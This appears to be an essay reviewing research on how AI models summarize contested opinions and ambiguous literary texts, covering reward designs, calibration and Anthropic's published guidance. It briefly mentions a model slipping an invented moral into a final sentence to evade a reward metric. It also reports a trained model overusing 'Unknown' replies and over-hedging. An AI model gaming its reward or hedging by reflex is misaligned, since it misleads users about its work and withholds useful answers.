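Suppose one critic likes both the plot and the pacing, another likes only the plot, and a third likes neither. "Good plot, bad pacing" matches the second critic's verdict and differs from each of the others on one point, for a total of two differences. Every other verdict has a total of at least three, so the summary would be "good plot, bad pacing".

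The example also shows a possible flaw. If the method simply adds up the differences, it always picks the majority view on each aspect and gives a mixed verdict only when the critics are evenly split. The summary would omit the view of the critic who disliked the plot, which is the kind of omission the researchers wanted to prevent.

They report that the method made smaller models' summaries much better at handling disagreement. GPT-5 and a medium-sized Qwen model could already handle it reasonably well when they combined the reviews themselves. Critics held directly opposed views on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films.

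The researchers tested the method on opinions about films and did not ask models to interpret them. The method could help summarize a debate over whether a novel is any good. It fits competing interpretations poorly, because they aren't positive and negative scores on a shared list. A compromise between "the rose is England" and "the rose is innocence" would be an interpretation that no critic has proposed.

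### Rewarding what readers learn

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, reward a text according to the predictions it allows its readers to make. They first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on a topic, and another model combined these into one paragraph with statements of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, for instance, the combined version would express high confidence in that answer. Llama learned to write paragraphs of this kind. A simulated reader then used each new paragraph to assign probabilities to the answers to a related question, and Llama received the reward

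> log(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

This reward discourages overconfidence. If someone reading the text gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the reward is −0.51, but at 0.05 it falls to −3.0. On average, the reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. After training on trivia questions, the model expressed its confidence much more accurately than models trained only to get facts right, and it answered correctly about as often or more often. Its confidence was also expressed more accurately on science questions and in short biographies.

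None of these texts were literary, and the test on biographies filtered out subjective claims, which would include most interpretations. But the reward could work for an ambiguous story if the "correct answer" were the reply of a randomly chosen person who had read the original. In the invented figures for *The Turn of the Screw* from the reader-distribution test, 45% of readers think the ghosts are real, 40% think the governess is deluded and 15% are undecided. A summary that led people to expect exactly this split would score −1.01 on average. One that presented the ghosts as real and led people to expect an 80/10/10 split would score −1.37. A summary that described the ambiguity openly might lead people to expect 45/45/10 and would score −1.02, almost the maximum. The simple comparison of readers' own answers would have penalized that summary heavily.

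The confidence statements in the initial training come from how often the model repeats a claim, so they would need a different source for a poem. Otherwise, a reading that appeared in 80% of the model's summaries merely from habit could be labelled "80% likely", whatever critics thought.

Another possible reward comes from *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, which treats a claim as flawed if a model has to rewrite it. A summary could receive a higher reward when its claims needed fewer changes. The paper describes the rewrites as a richer feedback signal than a yes-or-no verdict, and notes that in fields like mathematics, checkers can also improve models during training. This idea is the closest to literary summarizing because the researchers applied their rewrites to summaries of amateur stories, though only for evaluation. Because the metric ignores commentary, a model could move an invented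 moral into a final sentence that began "Overall, this is a story about" without reducing its reward.

### Anthropic's published guidance

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what Anthropic intends for its Claude models and says that it plays a crucial role in training. The January 2026 version asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user wants help with the flow of an essay, for example, changing its content would be too liberal.

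By the same reasoning, a user who asks for a summary probably doesn't want a new thesis. The example concerns editing, however, and a student who asks for the key points of a poem may well want an interpretation. The constitution also tells Claude to identify the "most plausible interpretation" of what users want. That is sensible for requests but would be a poor way to read an ambiguous poem, where the most plausible reading may be only one of several the poet intended.

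The document warns that Claude's behavior may not always match its ideals, so the document is evidence of Anthropic's aims, not of how Claude summarizes poems. It also rejects a "hedge-everything" style of help, which several of these remedies could produce.

### What the remedies cost

Most of them make answers longer. Razeghi's full design would add assumptions, evidence labels and a list of ambiguities to each reading, which for an eight-line poem would be many times longer than the poem. People usually ask for a summary to save time. A short description with one sentence about what the text leaves open would often be enough, and the user could then ask for the competing readings.

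Listing readings can also create a false balance between strong and weak ones. Black complained that a paraphrase gives every implication of a metaphor equal weight, and a list of interpretations can do the same to critics' readings. If a summary gives one line to the decay of a flower and one to the Industrial Revolution, a student may think the poem supports both equally well. Razeghi would label unsupported readings as hypotheses, but that wouldn't rank the supported ones. Percentages would seem more precise, but it's unclear whether a 30% chance that the rose is England would mean the share of critics who hold that view or the strength of the evidence for it, which can differ greatly.

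A model can also avoid imposing an argument by saying very little. Saparina and Lapata found that their trained model sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as an interpretation and "Unknown" as the answer. It had learned this reply from its training examples and used it too often. Band and colleagues found that training for calibrated confidence led to more claims that were correct but less precise. In one of their biographies, the model gave percentages for an engineer's jobs at particular racing teams and used the word "certain" only for the claim that he had had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. A comparable summary of Blake's "The Sick Rose" would state with certainty only that the poem explores love.
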